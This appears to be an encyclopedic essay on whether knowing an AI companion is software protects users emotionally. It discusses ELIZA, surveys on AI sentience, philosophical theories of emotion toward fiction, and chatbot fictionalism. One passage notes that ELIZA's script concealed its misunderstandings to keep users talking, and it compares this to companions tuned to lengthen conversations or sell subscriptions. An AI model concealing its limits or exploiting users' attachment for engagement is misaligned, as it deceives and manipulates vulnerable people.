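# Does knowing that an AI is artificial protect people from its emotional influence?

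## What people know about an AI companion, and what protection would mean

An AI companion is a chatbot that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support, whether or not its maker sold it for that. Users generally know they are typing to software, but many still grow fond of it, confide in it and take its advice. Philosophers, psychologists and lawmakers disagree about whether knowing it is software limits its influence on users at all. The disagreement goes back to ELIZA, a program that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the mid-1960s, and to his reports about the people who talked to it.

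### ELIZA and its users

ELIZA worked by rearranging the user's own words. As Weizenbaum explained in *ELIZA* (1966), the program scanned each sentence for keywords, picked the highest-ranked one, and tried the rules attached to it. Each rule had a template that split the sentence into parts and a recipe that built a reply from them. For "It seems that you hate me", the template matches any words, then "you", then any words, then "me", which gives four parts. The recipe drops the opening words and puts the third part, "hate", into a stock phrase, so the program prints "What makes you think I hate you". The rule would work the same way with any other verb. When a sentence had no keyword, the program printed a filler such as "Please go on" or returned to something the user had mentioned earlier.

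The script that made ELIZA famous, DOCTOR, imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, who mostly turns a client's remarks back into questions. Weizenbaum chose this role because patients assume a psychiatrist's questions have a purpose. If a patient mentions a boat ride and the psychiatrist answers "Tell me about boats", the patient does not conclude that the psychiatrist has never heard of boats. Weizenbaum stressed that this assumption comes from the speaker, and that it sustains the speaker's sense that someone is listening and understands.

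The best-known story about ELIZA first appears in Weizenbaum's *Contextual Understanding by Computers* (1967). His secretary had watched him work on the program for a long time, and she asked to try it. "Of course, she knew she was talking to a machine," he wrote. After a few sentences she asked him, "Would you mind leaving the room, please?"

Later versions of the story add details to the 1967 paper's account of a single request. In a retelling by Richard Wallace, which Seton Hill University reproduces on a page about ELIZA, the secretary is outraged to learn that Weizenbaum can read the logs of every conversation. The 1967 paper mentions neither logs nor outrage. The headline of an IEEE Spectrum article, *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot*, refers to "people" rather than one secretary.

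In his most quoted sentence, Weizenbaum wrote that short exposure to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". David Berry's *The Limits of Computation* dates the sentence to 1967, but it is not in that year's paper. Willison (2026) dates it to 1976, the year of Weizenbaum's book *Computer Power and Human Reason*. The date matters because Weizenbaum's conclusion in 1967 was much milder. He took the secretary's request as a sign that the program kept up an illusion of understanding, observed that it did so by hiding its misunderstandings, and proposed that future versions should reveal them. He expressed alarm later, in the book, where he recalled being "startled" at how deeply people became involved with the program and how readily they treated it as a person (quoted in Berry).

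It is less clear than the legend suggests how many of those people knew what they were talking to. Weizenbaum reported in 1966 that some subjects were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human, and Invention & Technology's *Joe and Eliza* quotes an MIT professor who remembered being amazed at how many people did not understand that it was a computer. Weizenbaum also told first-time users to imagine a problem, pretend that they were talking to a psychiatrist and stay in the role, so someone who typed as if to a psychiatrist was following instructions. A person may also want privacy for a diary without believing that the diary understands. The story shows that knowing ELIZA was a machine did not stop one woman from wanting to be alone with it, but it does not show how she would have behaved with a human being at the other end.

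### Four things a person may know

A user who knows she is talking to a machine may know little else about it. People easily confuse this knowledge with other things a user may or may not know, and a claim that knowledge protects people can mean any of them.

The simplest fact a person can know about an AI companion is that it is an AI. Disclosure laws mainly require companies to state this, which is called an identity disclosure. People often know it already. In research on persuasion, nearly all participants recognised a chatbot without any label.

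A user may also think, without knowing, that the companion has no feelings. Experts still dispute how anyone could establish this, and many people believe the opposite. In the newest survey, Sentience Institute's *People More Worried about AI and Care Less about AI Welfare* (2026), about 17% of 1,344 US adults said in November 2026 that some current AIs are sentient. The figure was 18% in 2021, before ChatGPT, and about one in five in 2023, according to Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024). With a margin of error of about three points, these figures show no clear change over the years in which chatbots became an everyday tool. The share of people who saw emotions in AI did rise between 2021 and 2023, but it had fallen back by 2026.

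Other reported figures are much higher. Reinecke, in *Humanizing Chatbots Is Hard To Resist*, cites a study in which 67% of participants attributed some degree of consciousness to ChatGPT. The psychologists Clara Colombatto and Steve Fleming surveyed 300 people in the United States for that study, according to the University of Waterloo's *Is AI conscious?* Most of the gap between 17% and 67% probably comes from the wording of the question, since "some degree" includes everyone who doesn't give a flat no. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, instead asked for the probability that AI systems already had subjective experience, meaning that there is something it is like to be them. In May 2024, the median answer was 5% among 825 US adults and 1% among 582 AI researchers. The averages were higher, at 16% and 12%, because a minority in both groups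 gave large numbers. Someone who puts the chance at 5% might well be counted as believing that AI is conscious in one survey but not in another.

The belief that AI is sentient or conscious is more common among the people for whom it might matter most. In *Digital Companionship* (2025), 27.7% of people who used Replika, an app sold as a companion, said that AI is already sentient, compared with 8.9% of ChatGPT users. Colombatto and Fleming likewise found that heavier users of ChatGPT attributed more consciousness to it. Neither result shows whether the use or the belief came first. Advertising may also play a part, since *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) found the effect described in its title.

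People may also know how an AI works. Weizenbaum had hopes for this kind of knowledge. His 1966 paper opens with the claim that once someone explains a program in plain language, "its magic crumbles away" and the observer thinks he could have written it himself. But Weizenbaum was writing about how intelligent a program seems, not how comforting it is. ELIZA's rules also fit on a few printed pages, while no such list exists for a large language model, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers set by training. Technical knowledge doesn't guarantee the belief that nobody is there, either. Reinecke cites Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer whose job included testing the language model LaMDA for discriminatory speech, and who came to believe that it was sentient. Lemoine knew that LaMDA was an AI, and presumably knew more than most people about how such models work.

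A user can also know the companion's purpose, meaning what somebody has set it up to get the user to think or do. Telling the user this is an intent disclosure. Even ELIZA had a purpose that could be disclosed, since Weizenbaum wrote in 1967 that one of DOCTOR's main aims was to keep the conversation going, even if that meant concealing its misunderstandings. A user could know that ELIZA was a program, and roughly how it matched words, without knowing this aim. The commercial counterpart would be a companion that a company has tuned to lengthen conversations or sell a subscription. Psychologists use the term persuasion knowledge for a person's awareness that someone is trying to persuade them, and how.

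### Knowing a fact and having it in mind

People can know something without thinking of it. In an experiment that Reinecke describes, the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of moving geometric shapes and asked them to write down what happened. All but one described the shapes as fighting, chasing or wanting to escape. Probably none of them, if asked, would have said that a triangle has wishes.

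Surveys about chatbots can measure either an impression or a belief. In the Global Dialogues survey, 36.3% of respondents had felt that an AI truly understood their emotions or seemed conscious, according to AI for Humanity's newsletter *Sigmund Droid*. That question was about an impression someone once had, so the figure is unsurprisingly higher than when US adults are asked whether they think any AI is sentient. The same person could truthfully answer yes to the first question and no to the second.

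In *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, Banks and Li (2026) tested whether describing an AI as having a mind changes how people judge it as a companion. Passers-by at fairs, shopping venues and a museum chatted for fifteen minutes with a Replika companion called Jackie. Beforehand, half read that Jackie simulates warmth "without any mind or emotion behind it", while the rest read that Jackie's warmth rests on deep mind and emotion. Everyone knew that Jackie was an AI. Most doubted that it would make a good companion. Those who read that it had a mind were somewhat less doubtful on one measure, the sense of being present and in step with a partner, but not about whether Jackie could inspire or better them.

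Banks and Li describe their experiment as a test of salience, or how readily the idea of a machine mind comes to a person, but it may also have changed what people believed, because the two descriptions made opposite claims about Jackie. A cleaner test of attention would tell people only what they already accept. Some participants also needed no prompting to think about a machine mind. In the chat logs, they asked Jackie directly whether it had a mind or considered itself alive.

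### What protection would mean

Protection could mean protection from any of four outcomes that recur in the research, and each may change without the others. Momentary feeling is what a person feels during a conversation or just after it, such as comfort, warmth or the sense of being heard. Attachment is a lasting bond, in which a person seeks closeness, turns to the other for comfort and suffers at separation. Persuasion is a change in what someone believes or does because of a message. Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation, but its core is influence that works by hiding its purpose or exploiting a weakness, such as loneliness, rather than by offering reasons.

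For any of these outcomes, protection is a difference between two groups:

protection = average outcome among people who lack the knowledge − average outcome among otherwise similar people who have it

A positive result means that knowing the AI is artificial reduces the outcome, zero means that it makes no difference, and a negative result means that it increases the outcome. "Protection" here covers good outcomes as well as bad ones. If knowing that a chatbot wrote a kind message halves the comfort a reader takes from it, that counts as protection.

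By this definition, knowing that a companion is software could protect even people who love it, since they might have loved it more without that knowledge. The definition also requires that the people being compared be otherwise similar. Replika users differ from ChatGPT users in what they believe about sentience, but they also chose a different product, perhaps for reasons that go with stronger attachment, so comparing the two groups cannot isolate the effect of the belief. A user's confidence that "I know it's only a program" does not measure protection either, because people may have an illusion of invulnerability, believing they are harder to influence than they are.

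Researchers usually get similar groups by assigning people at random, but what they then tell those people matters a great deal. Suppose a chatbot writes one consoling reply to people who have just lost their jobs, and each person rates how comforting it is from 0 to 10.

In one study design, all readers see the same reply, but researchers tell half of them that a volunteer wrote it and truthfully tell the other half that an AI did. The misled readers average 7 and the others average 6. This one-point difference is the label effect, the change in people's response when the same words are attributed to an AI instead of a human. It measures the effect of believing that a human wrote the reply. Users of a companion app never believed that, so the label effect can't be used to predict how a notice in the app would affect them.

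Now suppose that nobody lies. Half of the readers see the label "written by an AI" and the other half see no label. If nine in ten of the unlabelled readers guess correctly anyway, the label changes the beliefs of only the remaining tenth. If believing in a human author makes a difference of one point, the expected difference between the groups is a tenth of a point, which a study of ordinary size would miss. That result would be useful for predicting what happens if a company adds a label, but it would not show that the knowledge itself makes no difference, since in this example the effect of knowing is ten times the difference between the groups.

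A third experiment would take people who have used a companion for months and remind half of them that it is an AI. Both groups already know this, so any difference between them would come from bringing the knowledge to mind, from the interruption, or from how it feels to be told again. If the reminder doesn't change how much comfort people feel, the knowledge may still have had an effect on the first day. This design couldn't detect that effect because it has no group without the knowledge. Weizenbaum proposed related experiments in 1966, in which some subjects would believe that a person in another room was typing. He asked what the others, who had been told the truth, would come to believe about the machine.

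### Three views of what knowledge does

The first view is that knowing an AI is artificial protects people from its emotional influence. This is the common-sense view, and most disclosure rules are based on it. On this view, people who know that no person is behind the words will discount the sympathy in them, hold back from a bond that nobody can return, and examine the advice more carefully. If people are still hurt or misled, the remedy is to give them more information or state it more clearly.

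Others hold that people who know a companion is artificial feel much the same as they would if they did not know. On this view, people respond to signs of a social partner, such as a question about their day or a remembered name, without first judging what is producing those signs.

The least intuitive view is that knowing a companion is artificial can deepen a person's feelings for it or make them less guarded. Someone may confide more in a machine because no one is there to judge or gossip. A user who feels immune may stop watching for influence. A lonely person reminded yet again that the companion is not human may feel lonelier and turn to it for comfort.

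## Why people feel for characters they know are not real

Long before there were companion apps, philosophers debated whether knowledge can stop a feeling, usually with fiction as their example. A reader can weep over Anna Karenina, the heroine of Tolstoy's novel, without ever thinking that she existed. Fiction is in one way an easier case than a chatbot, because there is little doubt about what the reader knows. People disagree about whether an AI has feelings, but nobody thinks there is a real Anna Karenina who has them.

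### The paradox of fiction

Philosophers call the puzzle the paradox of fiction. It consists of three claims, each of which seems true when taken alone. Stacie Friend, in *Fiction and Emotion*, words them roughly like this:

1. People feel genuine, ordinary emotions towards fictional characters and events.
2. People do not feel such emotions towards things that they do not believe exist.
3. People do not believe that fictional characters and events exist.

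These three claims cannot all be true: readers pity Anna, people pity only those they believe to exist, and readers do not believe that Anna exists. The first two imply that readers believe she exists, which contradicts the third.

The claim that most needs defending is that emotion requires a belief in its object (the belief requirement). If a woman tells you about her lover's death and you then learn that she made it up, your pity disappears. Friend gives another example, in which someone merely imagines that her best friend has betrayed her. She does not become angry with him, and people would think her irrational if she did.

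The modern debate began with the philosopher Colin Radford's 1975 paper *How Can We Be Moved by the Fate of Anna Karenina?* The list of three claims came later, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotional Responses to Fiction*.

### Emotions that are real but irrational

Radford thought that a reader's sadness is real but makes no sense. He wrote that feeling for fictional characters "involves us in inconsistency and so incoherence". He argued against the explanation that absorbed readers forget the story is invented. If they forgot, they would not get the pleasure that usually comes with a sad or frightening story. They would also try to do something when a character came under attack, or at least think that they should.

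The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Paradox of Fiction* interprets Radford's belief requirement as a rule about rational emotion. On that reading, people who feel for Anna without believing in her break the rule, but there is no contradiction. In a 1977 follow-up paper, Radford called the fear of a film monster a "brute" response that overrides what viewers know about the monster. They then laugh at themselves for being frightened because they know it is only a film. He thought such responses also occur outside fiction. People urge on their team from the couch, knowing that it makes no difference to the match, and they fear death even if they think of it as a dreamless sleep.

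One objection is that Radford treats a story as if it were a lie. In *The Philosophy of Horror*, Noël Carroll (1990) argued that pity for the woman with the invented lover disappears because another emotion, such as anger or embarrassment at having been fooled, replaces it. Novelists do not fool their readers, so no such emotion replaces the pity. Carroll suggested a test in which a psychologist describes some situations and asks how each one makes you feel, without telling you which of them happened. If you said that one was very sad and then learned it was made up, you would probably not take back your answer. Carroll offers this as an intuition, not a finding, but it is hard to imagine many people responding differently.

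Carroll also doubted that the feeling is irrational. He argued that it involves no contradiction and may be part of how human beings are built, and that people who call it silly are appealing to some code of courage or practicality. Friend adds that readers of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* can give many reasons for pitying its heroine, Sethe, whereas a man with a phobia of a gentle dog usually admits he has no good reason for his fear.

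Radford had already granted part of this, since he called these responses "very 'natural'". He would answer that a natural response can still be incoherent. The two sides are partly arguing about what it means for an emotion to be correct. Pity for Anna fails if the object of the emotion must exist, but passes if the story only has to give good reasons for pity. Neither standard settles whether knowing that Anna is fictional weakens the pity. That question matters more for AI companions, because a user could miss a chatbot just as much even if missing it were irrational.

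### Half-believing the story

According to illusion theories, audiences do believe in what they see or read. The best-known phrase for this is "willing suspension of disbelief", which the poet Samuel Taylor Coleridge used in 1817. On the simplest interpretation, readers of *Dracula* put aside their knowledge that the vampire does not exist and fear him as they would a real one.

Carroll rejected the idea that audiences suspend their disbelief in fiction. He argued that people cannot believe things at will, as anyone can check by trying to believe that 5 + 7 = 1492. They do sometimes suspend a belief, but only after something has cast doubt on it, and nothing in *Dracula* casts doubt on the belief that vampires are made up. Readers must also know that they are reading a novel in order to know that they should suspend disbelief, so they have to keep the very belief they are supposed to suspend.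 And a cinema audience that really believed in the monster would flee instead of enjoying the film.

The philosophers of art Kendall Walton and Gregory Currie argued against the idea that people feel for characters because they partly or briefly believe the characters are real. Walton argued that even "a mere suspicion" that a monster was real would make a normal person seriously consider calling the police, and no one in the cinema considers it. Currie allowed that people might have moments of forgetting that a story is fiction, though he doubted it, and thought these would be too brief to explain feelings that last for the length of a novel.

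The versions that survive best place the belief somewhere the viewer cannot inspect. Glenn Hartz proposed in 1999 that certain sights automatically produce real beliefs below the level of awareness, which conflict with what the viewer would say if asked. Jake Quilty-Dunn (2015) made a similar proposal about perception. The visual system handles a face on the screen much as it handles a face in the room, and forms the perceptual belief that a person is there, while the viewer's considered judgement is that nobody is. If the considered judgement governs what people deliberately do, it is no longer puzzling that they stay in their seats. (Tamar Gendler's idea of alief, an automatic response that can conflict with belief, belongs to the same family but does not count the response as a belief.)

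Carroll objected to the perceptual version on the grounds that watching a film is not much like seeing people. A film has a frame, the print may be scratched, and viewers cannot see more of an actor by moving their heads. These are good objections for films, but they have less force for chatbots, because a text message from an AI companion can look exactly like one from a friend unless somebody adds a label.

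### Charles and the green slime

Walton argues in *Fearing Fictions* (1978) that people do not literally fear or pity fictional characters. His example is Charles, who is watching a horror film in which a green slime oozes towards the camera. In Futility Closet's retelling, *Fiction and Feeling* (2014), Charles may shriek as the slime comes closer, but he never considers leaving the cinema. Charles says afterwards that he was afraid of the slime. Walton disagrees, because he takes it as common sense that fear involves believing one is in danger, and Charles does not believe he is.

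To explain what Charles does feel, Walton turned to children's games. He defines make-believe as imagining guided by an object, which he calls a prop, and by rules about what to imagine. When children agree that globs of mud are pies, the mud is the prop. The size of each glob determines the size of the pie, and if Johnnie throws a glob at Mary, then in the game he throws a pie at her. The children don't need to state these rules or even think of them.

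The film is a prop too, and Walton's account of Charles goes in steps:

1. The pictures on the screen make it true, in Charles's game, that a slime is coming towards him.
2. Charles knows this. He has a real belief, but it is a belief about what is true in the game.
3. The belief sets off a pounding heart, tense muscles and a rush of adrenaline, all of which he can feel. Walton calls this state quasi-fear.
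4. Because Charles is in this state, and because of what caused it, it is true in the game that he is afraid. Outside the game he is not.

Much the same thing happens when a father plays a monster and chases his child round the house. The child runs off screaming, then comes straight back to be chased again.

The account also solves other puzzles. A child who has heard *Jack and the Beanstalk* many times knows that Jack will escape and still finds the story exciting. Walton argues that she does not know it in her game of make-believe, which starts again with every reading. Similarly, someone who dislikes happy endings may hope in the game that the heroine gets away, while really wanting a story in which she doesn't.

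Carroll replied that he remembered being horrified by *The Exorcist*, that the person beside him could see it, and that he was not pretending. If he had been pretending, he could have stopped, and he could also have made himself enjoy *The Green Slime*, a bad film whose monsters frighten nobody. People watching a film also lack the sense of playing that players of a game generally have. Hartz described going to a tear-jerker with his teenage daughter. He thought it had no artistic merit and could not wait for it to end, but he had to hide his tears in his hood on the way to the car.

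Much of this criticism does not apply to what Walton claimed, as several philosophers have pointed out. Alex Neill, who rejects the theory on other grounds, wrote in 1991 that quasi-fear is not feigned. Charles's sensations are real, and the only question is whether they amount to fear. Friend likewise stresses that Walton does not consider such feelings weaker or easier to control than ordinary ones. Walton also held that much imagining is spontaneous, so people can feel more like its spectators than its authors. This answers the objection based on *The Exorcist*, but it is less convincing about Hartz, who cried even though he was trying to stay out of the game.

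If a quasi-emotion can feel just like an emotion and be just as strong, the best account of the difference is that a quasi-emotion stays separate from a person's attitudes outside the fiction. Philosophers say that people quarantine what they imagine. Children at a pretend tea party imagine that the cups are full and believe that they are empty, and the two do not clash. Friend suggests that feelings can work in the same way. Suppose you think that Richard III was a good king whom Tudor propagandists slandered. At a performance of Shakespeare's play, you may condemn him and feel that he deserves his death. You can join the Richard III Society the next day without having changed your mind, because what you felt in the theatre had no bearing on your opinion of the real king.

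However, emotions about fiction are not completely separate from real life. People blame a reader who feels glee at a murder in a novel, but not one who merely imagines the murder, so they apparently take the emotion to be part of the reader's real character. Many people also think that novels have taught them how to feel about situations in life. Friend herself argued in 2022 that no single feature, whether bodily, felt, motivational or evaluative, neatly separates fictional emotions from ordinary ones. Philosophers known as chatbot fictionalists apply Walton's account to people who talk to chatbots. For users of AI companions, a good deal depends on whether their fondness stays within the game of make-believe or changes what they want from friends.

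### Thoughts without belief

The most popular answer is that emotion does not require belief. Peter Lamarque (1981) considered the same tension between feeling fear and knowing there is no danger, and concluded that thoughts can frighten people whether or not they believe them. Carroll developed this view, called the thought theory, at length.

Carroll distinguishes thoughts from beliefs. Someone who believes a proposition has it in mind and is committed to its truth, but a person can also think it without that commitment, as anyone can with the proposition that Dracula is at the window. In Carroll's view, the content of the thought frightens the reader, here Dracula with all the nasty properties Bram Stoker gave him. The event of thinking it is harmless.

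Carroll's evidence that emotion does not require belief comes mostly from outside fiction. A person standing near a precipice, with a firm footing, nobody nearby and no intention of jumping, still feels a chill at the thought of going over the edge. Another imagines her hand passing between the gears of a machine and finds that she is gripping that hand. Carroll suggests that reacting so readily to a thought would have been useful in evolution. Disgust is an even clearer example. If a guest at a dinner party tells a story about a severed head falling into a food processor in a hospital cafeteria, the others will ask him to stop, and they will still want him to stop if he says that he invented it.

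Carroll also argued that when a film becomes too frightening, people look away from the screen or think about something dull, like the payments on a new car. They do not try to persuade themselves that the monster is unreal, because they already know that and it has not helped. If he is right, people calm themselves by shifting their attention, and knowing that the monster is unreal does little. He reports no data on this, and parents do tell frightened children that it's only a film. But the psychologist Paul Harris has found that things they imagine can overwhelm very young children even when they know those things are not real, and that older children get better at managing the feeling. Control of the emotion seems to improve with age more than knowledge of the facts does.

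In a 1982 reply to Lamarque, Radford objected that he knows a moving picture of slime cannot harm him, so if it frightens him, his fear is as irrational as before. Carroll's distinction between a thought and its content answers part of this objection, because nobody claims to be afraid of a picture or of a mental event. The rest of the objection is the earlier dispute about what counts as irrational.

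The thought theory has more trouble explaining why some thoughts produce emotion and others do not. In Friend's example, a person imagines being betrayed by a best friend but does not get angry. A defender of the theory can answer that this thought has very little detail. Carroll says the story of the invented lover could sustain pity if the teller elaborated it enough and presented it as fiction, and presumably a novel about a friend's betrayal could make a reader angry for hours. But appealing to vividness explains little until someone can say in advance how vivid a thought must be to produce emotion.

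It is also unclear how far Lamarque and Walton disagree. Lamarque held that Charles feels real fear, but that he fears "the imagined slime" and does not literally fear the slime. *Responding to Fiction with Emotion and Imagination* reasonably objects that, for someone watching a film, fearing the slime may simply mean fearing the imagined slime. The debate continues in *On Charles's "Quasi-Fear"* (Hicham Jakha, 2025), which uses arguments about perception to defend the thought theory against Walton.

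### An outdated theory of emotion?

Some philosophers think the puzzle rests on a mistake about what emotions are. When Radford and Walton wrote in the 1970s, many of their colleagues held that every emotion contains a belief. Their reason was that a racing heart can accompany either fear or anger, and the belief that one is in danger seems to make it fear. On this theory, emotions require beliefs almost by definition.

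Few theorists now accept that fear requires a belief in danger. Phobias look like real fear without that belief. Other theorists argue that an emotion can start before any thought. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux described how a stimulus can set off the amygdala, a part of the brain involved in fear, before the signal reaches the cortex. Someone who sees a coiled shape in the dark jumps first and works out what it is afterwards. If emotions can begin this way, it is not surprising that a film can start one. *The fiction of paradox* goes further and argues that the puzzle depends on cognitive theories of emotion, in which it includes both Lamarque's and Walton's.

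Friend accepts that the belief requirement is now a minority view, but argues that emotions about fiction might still differ in kind from ordinary ones, for reasons that have nothing to do with definitions. Pity for Sethe lacks the wish to help that comes with ordinary pity. It is unreasonable to stay angry with a friend you believe is innocent, but not to pity a woman you believe never existed. The comparison with phobias is also imperfect, because the man with the phobia avoids the dog, and we would doubt that he was afraid if he happily stroked it.

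Quick reactions cannot explain everything, either. A startled viewer is not yet afraid of anything in particular, and there is no obvious equivalent of a startle for pity or regret, which may build up over several hundred pages. Theorists who think emotions start without thought agree that thought affects what happens next. In *Alien*, a cat leaps out of hiding, and the audience's fright turns to relief when they see it is only the cat, just as a person stops being afraid on realising that the coiled shape is a rope.

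Learning that a supposed snake is a rope can end the fear because the person no longer has a snake in mind. But someone who knows that the slime is fictional still sees it coming toward him. Knowing that an AI companion is software is more like the second case, because the kind message is still on the screen and means what it meant before.

### Why nobody climbs onto the stage

Radford noticed that people who care very much about Mercutio's death in *Romeo and Juliet* do not challenge his killer, Tybalt, to a duel. If their feeling is so strong, something must be stopping them from acting on it.

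The simplest explanation for why audiences pity characters but don't try to help them is that deliberate action needs beliefs even if emotion doesn't. Pity may make someone want to help, but to act on that wish she needs to believe that a person needs help and that she could do something. A member of the audience believes neither. On this view, knowing that a character isn't real keeps people from acting on their pity but doesn't change the pity itself.

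Philosophers who favour make-believe take people's failure to act on their feelings about fiction as a sign that the feelings themselves differ from ordinary emotions. According to Currie and Ian Ravenscroft, imagined beliefs and emotions use much of the same mental machinery as real ones, but run "offline", disconnected from the part that produces action. Walton's Charles may shriek and shrink back, but only within his game of make-believe.

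The fact that people don't act on their feelings for fictional characters is weaker evidence than it seems that those feelings differ from ordinary emotions. Someone who reads about a massacre that happened a hundred years ago believes the account and feels pity, but does nothing because it is too late to help. Derek Matravers and Berys Gaut have used such cases to argue that a lack of action does not distinguish fictional emotions from ordinary ones. The reasons for inaction do differ, since the reader of history cannot reach the victims, whereas the reader of a novel knows that there are none. *The paradox(es) of pitying and fearing fictions* also distinguishes these two kinds of inaction, and concludes that people can pity fictional characters but cannot rationally fear them.

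Audiences at horror films cover their eyes and scream, and some leave. These actions make sense even for viewers who don't believe in the monster, because they change only what the viewer sees or feels.

Knowing that a character is not real may keep theatregoers in their seats because it leaves them nothing sensible to do. If so, the same knowledge will not stop users from acting on their feelings for a companion chatbot. In a theatre, almost any way of acting on pity for Mercutio would require Mercutio to exist. A user who is fond of a chatbot can answer it, stay up late with it, tell it secrets, pay for a subscription or follow its advice without believing that anyone is there, and the chatbot will reply whatever she believes.

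### What each account predicts about knowledge

These philosophers were trying to explain familiar reactions, not to predict the results of experiments. But each account implies something about what would happen if people learned that the object of their feelings is unreal, or thought harder about that fact.

| Account | Does knowledge weaken the feeling? | Does it change the kind of feeling? | Does it block action? |
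|---|---|---|---|
| Radford: real but irrational | Not reliably, because the response overrides it; finding out that one has been told a lie does end the feeling | No, though it makes the feeling irrational | Yes |
| Illusion, as partial belief | Yes, and more so the more firmly a person has it in mind | No | Yes, as far as it removes the belief |
| Illusion, as perceptual belief | No | No | Yes, if the action is deliberate |
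| Walton: make-believe | Not necessarily | Yes, from an emotion to a quasi-emotion | Yes, outside the game |
| Thought theory | No, unless it draws attention away from the content | No | Yes, where the action depends on believing that someone is there |
| Emotion without prior thought | Not the first reaction, but it may affect what follows | No | Yes, apart from reflexes |

Only the theory of partial belief directly supports the common-sense view that knowledge protects people by weakening what they feel, and few philosophers now defend that theory. Most of the other theories say that knowledge affects something other than the strength of the feeling. Experiments that label the same story as fact or as fiction bear on the column about strength. They are less useful for the column about kind, because Walton allows that quasi-fear can be as intense as fear, and a rating from 0 to 10 would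 not distinguish the two. To test Walton's theory, a researcher would have to see whether someone who pities a character, or misses a chatbot, goes on to think and choose differently in the rest of life.

Carroll's argument against illusion theories suggests an indirect way that knowledge could make a feeling stronger, though none of the accounts includes that claim. Viewers would leave at once if they thought the slime was real, but because they know it isn't, they stay until the end, and some go to see the sequel. Knowing that something is unreal can make it feel safe to stay, and over months a person who feels safe may become far more involved than one who was wary at the start.

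It also matters when people learn the truth. The woman's listener loses his pity when he discovers the lie, while the reader of a novel knew from the first page and pities Anna anyway. Someone who finds out after a month that an online friend is a chatbot is in the listener's position, and anger at the deception could alone end the attachment. Most companion users are closer to the reader. If the thought theory is right, reminding them that the AI is artificial will reduce their feelings only as far as it distracts them from the conversation, and any interruption of the same length would have the same effect. An experiment on reminders would therefore need a comparison group that gets an equally distracting notice about something else.

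## The view that users are playing make-believe and are not deceived

Chatbot fictionalists think that a person who grows fond of a chatbot while knowing that it is software is no more confused than a reader who cries over Anna Karenina. On their view, the user treats the chatbot as a character in a game of make-believe, in Kendall Walton's sense, and the character can move her without her believing anything false about the program. This is a claim about what users believe, and it does not imply that they are safe.

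### From robot seals to chatbots

Philosophers applied the idea to robots before chatbots. PARO is a robot seal that carers use to calm people with dementia. Raffaele Rodogno related people's affection for PARO to the paradox of fiction. Paula Sweeney argued that people who respond to such a robot are dealing with both a physical object and a fictional character that they project onto it. They can be fond of the character and still know that the object feels nothing.

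*Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory, 2023) starts from the puzzle that people can learn from a chatbot's output even though most theories of meaning imply that it means nothing. Someone who asks Siri, Apple's voice assistant, for the capital of Burkina Faso and gets the answer "Ouagadougou" has learned something. Yet some of these theories require a speaker who intends to communicate, others require a speaker who follows conventions that she could have chosen to break, and others require the right causal links between words and the things they name. Current chatbots seem to meet none of these requirements.

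Mallory proposes that the output is literally meaningless but fictionally meaningful. When ELIZA prints "who else in your family takes care of you?", nobody has asked a question, but the string is enough like one to serve as a prop. It lets the user imagine that a character, the therapist DOCTOR, has asked a question. The program can portray a therapist without intending to, just as a doll can portray a baby. Walton had already imagined cracks in a rock that happen to spell out a story about three bears, which people could read and enjoy although nobody wrote it.

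Mallory tests the idea on Weizenbaum's secretary, who asked him to leave the room while she typed to ELIZA. If she had really believed that DOCTOR was an intelligent being, she would presumably also have believed that she was among the first people to meet a new form of life, and that it was mainly interested in her relationships. She might have worried about switching the computer off at night. It is simpler to suppose that she was typing about private matters and didn't want a colleague to watch. (Mallory concedes that Weizenbaum was there and he was not.)

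Mallory then argues more generally that people either believe chatbots are agents, which would be delusion on a possibly unprecedented scale, or only make-believe it, which he considers more plausible. This works well against the claim that every user is deluded, but it is a weaker argument for make-believe because there are other possibilities. A user might be unsure what to think, or might respond to kind words out of habit, without believing or pretending anything about who wrote them. Mallory accepts that some people are unsure and that others are wrong, such as those who argue with a bot on Twitter thinking it is a person.

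### Pretending without noticing

Many people who talk to an AI companion would deny that they are pretending. Joel Krueger and Tom Roberts, two philosophers at the University of Exeter, argue that people can pretend without consciously imagining anything. They can do so by being willing, without reflection, to act as if something were true, for instance by answering a companion's question as if a person had asked it.

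Their best example is the chatbot of the dead, a program that imitates how a particular dead person wrote or talked. Mourners know that the person is gone, so delusion is a poor explanation. Krueger and Osler argue that such chatbots can help some people continue their bond with the dead through what they call "habits of intimacy". *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (Voinea, Register and colleagues, 2026) quotes one user who described the experience in almost Waltonian terms. The user did not believe that the program brought the man back, but "wanted to pretend it was really him".

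The theory is more realistic if pretence can be unconscious, but it is also harder to test. Someone who says "you're welcome" to a supermarket checkout may be briefly pretending that the machine is a person, or may just be polite out of habit. If both count as make-believe, it is hard to think of any friendly behaviour towards a machine that would not.

Roberts has since pointed to behaviour that seems to fit make-believe better than belief. According to the University of Exeter's *"Fictional" chatbots help explain popularity of artificial intelligence*, which describes his 2026 paper, people have few qualms about switching a chatbot off or wiping its memory, and they don't worry that it is bored or lonely while they are away. They would surely hesitate if they thought somebody was there. Most people who use a chatbot to draft emails probably do behave this way. It is less clear that users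 of companion apps do, since some of them grieve when a company alters the companion. But grief alone would not refute Roberts, because readers mourn fictional characters too.

### What users say about it

The most quoted user in this debate is Ayrin, a 28-year-old woman who set up ChatGPT to act as her boyfriend and called him Leo. In *ChatGPT Is Not Your Friend*, Helton (2026) writes that she fell in love with the chatbot and is far from alone. Helton reports that 20% of high school students have used AI romantically or know someone who has. Many students may know the same user, so the share who have used AI romantically themselves could be much lower.

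Ayrin decided that her chatbot, Leo, should be dominant, possessive and protective, but also sweet, and she told it about her life and her sexual fantasies. The chatbot added to the story too, in one exchange building on a fantasy of hers by making up two other lovers for Leo. Voinea and colleagues interpret this as a game that the user and the chatbot write together. Ayrin said of Leo, "I don't actually believe he's real." Another woman said of her chatbot partner, "It's kind of like reading romance books." A third, Rosanna Ramos, who turned to chatbots while in an abusive relationship, knew that her AI partner was artificial but sometimes pretended otherwise.

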